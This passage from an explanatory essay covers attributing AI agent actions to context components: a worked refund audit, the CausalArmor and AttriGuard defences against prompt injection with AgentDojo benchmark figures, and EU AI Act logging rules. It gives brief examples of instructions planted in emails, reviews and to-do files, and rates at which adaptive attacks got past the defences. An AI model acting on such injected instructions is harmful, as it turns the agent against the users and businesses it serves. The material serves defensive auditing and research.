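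These percentages measure agreement with labels that a language model wrote. Software checked that each labelled cause came before the action, a language model reviewed whether the label made sense, and a language model redid the labels that failed. The paper's introduction mentions human review, but its description of the procedure includes none. Nobody removed the labelled component and ran the agent again. The labels therefore record which component looks like the cause to a reader, so a method that measured influence perfectly could disagree with them.

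Allowing only one primary cause for each action creates a further problem. The refund needed both the delay and a policy, and either policy document would do. A label that names only T, D1 or D2 leaves out something the agent needed, and a method that ranks another of them first scores lower. Chen and colleagues argue that a single cause gives methods a clear target and makes labelling more consistent, but they acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations.

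The labels are most convincing for planted instructions. If an agent asked to summarise an email sends money to a stranger whose account number appears only in that email, a reader can be confident about the cause without a rerun. The labels are least convincing for ordinary actions with several good reasons behind them. Replay could test both kinds of label by continuing every trajectory ten times with the labelled component and ten times without it. This would take about 27,000 partial runs and show how many of the labelled causes had a large total effect.

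## What an audit of a single decision can establish

To explain a single refund, an auditor needs a record complete enough to run the decision again. A payments log showing that the agent refunded $40 at 14:02 isn't enough. The record should contain:

- the exact text the model received before the refund call, in order, including tool definitions and any encrypted items
- the versions of the model and the harness, and the sampling settings
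- the agent's full output
- the source of each document, tool output and memory, and who could edit it
- the state of the order database and other tools, if the auditor wants to replay earlier steps

### From the log to a shortlist

Suppose the record is complete and the model is still available. The auditor wants to know why the agent refunded this customer, so she keeps the system prompt, the tool definitions and the customer's request fixed. She splits the rest of the context into 20 components, each a whole document, a stored memory, or a tool call with its reply. They include the tool output T ("order delayed"), the policy documents D1 and D2, and a memory M, which records that customers gave high ratings after earlier refunds. The agent wrote no reasoning before the refund call. The action score is the probability that the agent calls the refund tool next.

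The auditor starts by removing each component and each pair, which takes 211 runs. Removing T lowers the refund probability from 0.90 to 0.05. No other single removal matters, but removing D1 and D2 together lowers the probability to 0.40. Removing all 20 components lowers it to 0.05, so something else must support the refund when both policy documents are gone. To find it, the auditor leaves both documents out and removes each remaining component except T, one at a time, which takes 17 more runs. Removing M now lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.05. The single and pair removals missed M because it matters only when both documents are gone.

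Four components, each either present or removed, give 16 combinations. The auditor tests each combination twice, once with the other 16 components present and once with them removed. This checks for causes the screening could have missed, such as a rule that appears in three other places. In this example, the two sets of results match.

| Tool output T | Policy documents | Memory M | Combinations | Refund probability |
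|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | at least one kept | kept or removed | 6 | 0.90 |
| kept | both removed | kept | 1 | 0.40 |
| kept | both removed | removed | 1 | 0.05 |
| removed | any | kept or removed | 8 | 0.05 |

### Repeated samples and substitutions

The agent could also refund the customer through a different tool, which this action score would miss. The auditor therefore samples the agent 100 times on each of the most important contexts and counts any refund to this customer, through any tool. In some of these contexts, the removed text is replaced with a substitute instead of leaving a gap. The results below are invented, but the intervals are calculated from them.

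| Context | Refunds in 100 runs | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 91 | |
| Without T | 5 | 86 (79 to 93) |
| Without D1 | 88 | 3 (−5 to 11) |
| Without D2 | 90 | 1 (−7 to 9) |
| Without M | 92 | −1 (−9 to 7) |
| Without D1 and D2 | 42 | 49 (38 to 60) |
| Without D1, D2 and M | 4 | 87 (80 to 94) |
| T reads "the parcel is running late" | 89 | 2 (−6 to 10) |
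| T reads "order delivered" | 6 | 85 (78 to 92) |
| D1 and D2 both rule out refunds for delays | 2 | 89 (83 to 95) |

Paraphrasing T makes little difference, but replacing it with "order delivered" nearly eliminates refunds, so the agent was responding to the delay and not just to the presence of a tool output. With no policy in the context, the memory of earlier refunds still leads to a refund in 42 runs out of 100, so it can fill in for a missing policy. The last row shows that the memory doesn't override a policy that forbids the refund, since the agent then almost never gives one. Deleting the policy could not have shown this.

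### Wording the finding

The data support a statement such as this:

With the original model version and settings, the agent issued a refund in 91 of 100 repeat runs. Removing the report of a delay reduced this to 5. Removing both policy documents reduced it to 42, but removing just one made no detectable difference. Removing the memory of earlier refunds also made no detectable difference while both policy documents were present. When both documents were removed, the memory accounted for most of the remaining refunds.

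The results don't support the claim that the agent relied on D1, because D2 could have supplied the same rule. They also don't show that the memory had no effect in the original run, since the interval includes a fall of up to 7 points. The auditor can't draw conclusions about the effect of the system prompt, which never varied, or about what the agent would have done if D1 had been missing from the start of the conversation.

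The rates describe what the model tends to do, but we can also use them to put limits on how likely it is that this particular refund depended on T. Imagine running the model on 100 sets of random draws, once with T and once without it. With T, 91 of the sets lead to a refund. Without T, only 5 do, so at least 86 of the 91 refunds, or 94 percent, depended on T. For the two policy documents together, the same reasoning gives at least 49 of the 91, or 54 percent. It also gives at most 58 of the 91, or 64 percent, because only 58 of the 100 sets lead to no refund without the documents. Sampling error widens these ranges. Even with unlimited runs, an auditor who can't reproduce the model's random draws could say only that this refund had a 54 to 64 percent chance of depending on the policy documents.

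### If the model or the tools are no longer available

If the provider has retired the model, the auditor can no longer run the perturbation experiment. The auditor can still read the text, and a ten-digit order number that appears only in T still shows where the agent got it. Experiments on a newer version show only what that version would do. The auditor can test the newer version as a stand-in by running it on the full context. A refund rate of 30 percent instead of 91 would rule it out, but a matching rate is weaker evidence because the two versions may still respond differently when documents are missing.

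A company that uses an open model can archive the weights. One that uses a closed model can run a small set of perturbations soon after each high-stakes action and store the results.

If the model still runs but the tools can't be replayed, the auditor can still run every experiment in the two tables above, because they need only recorded text. The auditor can't establish total effects, such as whether the agent would have searched again and found D2 if its first search had not returned D1. Simulated tools can suggest an answer, but its reliability depends on how accurate the simulation is.

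### From influence to responsibility

Suppose the audit finds that a component drove the action. It is tempting to conclude that the component's author is responsible, but the argument needs several premises:

1. The component made the action more likely.
2. A particular person wrote the part that made the difference.
3. That text, read reasonably, told the agent to do what it did.
4. Nobody else should have prevented the agent from acting on it.
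5. That person is therefore responsible for the action.

Perturbation experiments mainly test premise 1, and redundancy can make even those results misleading. If different teams wrote D1 and D2, each can truthfully say that the refund would have been just as likely without its document. The auditor should report the combined effect of both documents so that neither team can use the other as an excuse.

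Premise 2 depends on who could write to the component. A policy document may have an edit history, but anyone might be able to post on a page of customer reviews. The shop's database may have copied "order delayed" from a courier's system. The agent itself may have written the memory, in response to customer ratings and under a developer's rules. A document may also have changed since the agent read it, so the auditor needs the version the agent read.

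Premise 3 fails for T, which contains notice of a delay but no request. The premise is also doubtful when an instruction is ambiguous. Suppose D1 and D2 both contain the instruction "Refund delayed orders where appropriate." The auditor can replace this with "Refund all delayed orders" and then with "Refund delayed orders only after a manager approves." If the refund rate stays near 91 percent with the first version and falls sharply with the second, the agent behaved as though every delayed order qualified. This result doesn't settle whether the policy's author should have expected that reading, which people who know how the shop uses the phrase are better placed to judge.

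Premise 4 depends on whether the agent should have followed the text. An agent should normally follow the shop's refund policy, so if the policy is too generous, its author is an obvious person to ask. If a product review contains a command, the agent should not obey it. Whoever planted the command is responsible for the attack, but the developer who let an agent that can issue refunds read such reviews may share responsibility for the loss.

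Users can also hand over control deliberately. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. If the attacker adds an item, the agent is doing what the user asked when it carries that item out. In another example, the user tells the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The user has let the page's language determine whether Alice or Bob gets the email, but has not authorised an email to Carol. The paper acknowledges that causal attribution can't verify whether the delegated content is authentic. In both examples, a deletion test could show that the outside text strongly influenced the action, but the auditor has to read the user's request to judge whether the agent should have allowed that influence.

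### Detecting injected instructions while the agent runs

Some systems use attribution before an action takes effect. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, published in February, check each action that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as sending money. Their system compares the influence of the user's request with the influence of each tool result. For a proposed action Y and a piece of context X, the score is

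[log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X)] / number of tokens in Y.

A smaller model with 12 billion parameters computes the leave-one-out scores. If any tool result scores higher than the user's request, another model rewrites that result to remove instructions but keep relevant facts. The system also blanks out the agent's later reasoning, which may already have accepted the attacker's instruction, and the agent then chooses again. When the reasoning was not blanked out, the average attack success rate rose from 0.3 to 1.8 percent.

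AttriGuard, from March 2026, compares tool calls instead of scores. It queries the same model again with the same action history, but rewrites the tool outputs to keep their information while making them less like commands. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send it. If the model no longer proposes the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If the model proposes the same tool with different details, a second model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

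Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. The attack rates in the table are averages over three kinds of attack for CausalArmor and four for AttriGuard.

| Defence and agent model | Successful attacks: undefended, defended | Tasks completed without attacks: undefended, defended | Running time compared with no defence |
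|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2%, 0.5% | 53.6%, 56.3% | 1.3 times |
| CausalArmor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.2%, 0.2% | 89.4%, 82.5% | 1.3 times |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5%, 0.1% | 92.8%, 86.6% | 1.2 times |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9%, 0% | 57.6%, 67.4% | 2.8 times |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5%, 0% | 59.8%, 54.4% | 2.9 times |

The running times aren't directly comparable, because He and colleagues measured theirs during attacks. Under attack, CausalArmor took 1.4 to 2 times as long as no defence. It also lowered the two stronger models' utility by 6 to 7 points, a larger drop than the paper's phrase "close to the No Defense baseline" suggests. But a defence that cleaned every tool result gave similar protection, took 1.8 times as long, and left Gemini 3 Pro completing only 77.3 percent of tasks. Attribution helps here because the system intervenes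 less often.

Both defences also faced harder attacks. In a simulated shop where the attacker could read the conversation and rewrite the database, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 89 to 4 percent. In He et al.'s test of AttriGuard, an automated attacker that knew how the defence worked had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 7 percent of cases with Gemini and 10 percent with Llama, compared with 25 to 82 percent against the other defences tested.

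Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

number of steps × number of harmful actions × e^−(β + γ).

Here β measures how strongly the agent prefers the intended action once the suspect text is removed, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With 10 steps and 5 possible harmful actions, a limit of 1 percent requires β + γ to be about 8.5, so the intended action must be about 5,000 times as likely as each harmful one. The experiments don't test whether the agents met that condition, so the low attack rates are better evidence than the proof.

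Most of the known weaknesses are to be expected with any attribution method. Several texts may influence an action without any one of them standing out, and Kim and colleagues suggest testing groups of texts in future work. An attacker's goal may resemble a sensible part of the user's task, as it did in all the successful attacks on AttriGuard that He and colleagues examined. Long tasks give AttriGuard more chances to block a legitimate call. Kim and colleagues advise against using CausalArmor as the only protection.

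A warning from CausalArmor doesn't prove that someone attacked the agent. In the refund example, deleting "order delayed" lowers the log-probability of the refund by 2.89. Deleting the customer's message may lower it by less, especially if later text repeats the complaint. CausalArmor would then flag a legitimate tool output. A good rewrite of that output would keep the fact that the order was delayed, so the refund would still go ahead, slightly later. A false alarm like this is acceptable in a security check, but an auditor who treated the warning as proof of an attack would wrongly accuse the courier of planting an instruction.

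The stored results can still be useful evidence, particularly if the provider later retires the model. AttriGuard's second query goes to the model that acted, so its result shows how that model responded to altered text at the time. CausalArmor's scores come from the smaller model, so they are weaker evidence about the model that acted.

### Logging and explanation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in the sensitive areas listed in its Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples of these areas. An agent that handles ordinary shop refunds probably falls outside that list, but one that rejects job applicants could well fall within it.

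*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article specifies minimum log contents, such as the times of use and the input that produced a match, only for one group of biometric systems. It doesn't explicitly require anyone to store an agent's whole context or keep an old model available. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

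These duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Some earlier guides, such as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), give the old date of August 2026.

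The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

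The starting date of the Article 86 right is less clear. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment left this date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. Article 86 has no separate date, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

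A perturbation analysis uses logs, so it would not satisfy the duty to keep them. The logs that Article 12 requires might also not be enough for the analysis. Standards may eventually settle what an agent's logs must contain, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

The analysis could supply part of the explanation that Article 86 requires. It can identify facts and rules that changed the output, and these may be among the main elements of the decision. The deployer would still have to explain what the AI system was meant to do, whether a person reviewed its output, and how that output led to the decision. A rejected job applicant is also unlikely to understand a table of attribution scores.

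*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge those decisions effectively. A substitution test suits that purpose better than a ranking of causes. If an agent rejected an applicant after reading the wrong employment dates, the deployer could correct the dates, run the agent again several times, and report how often it still rejected the application. Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require such a test, but the applicant could judge from the result whether the error was worth contesting.
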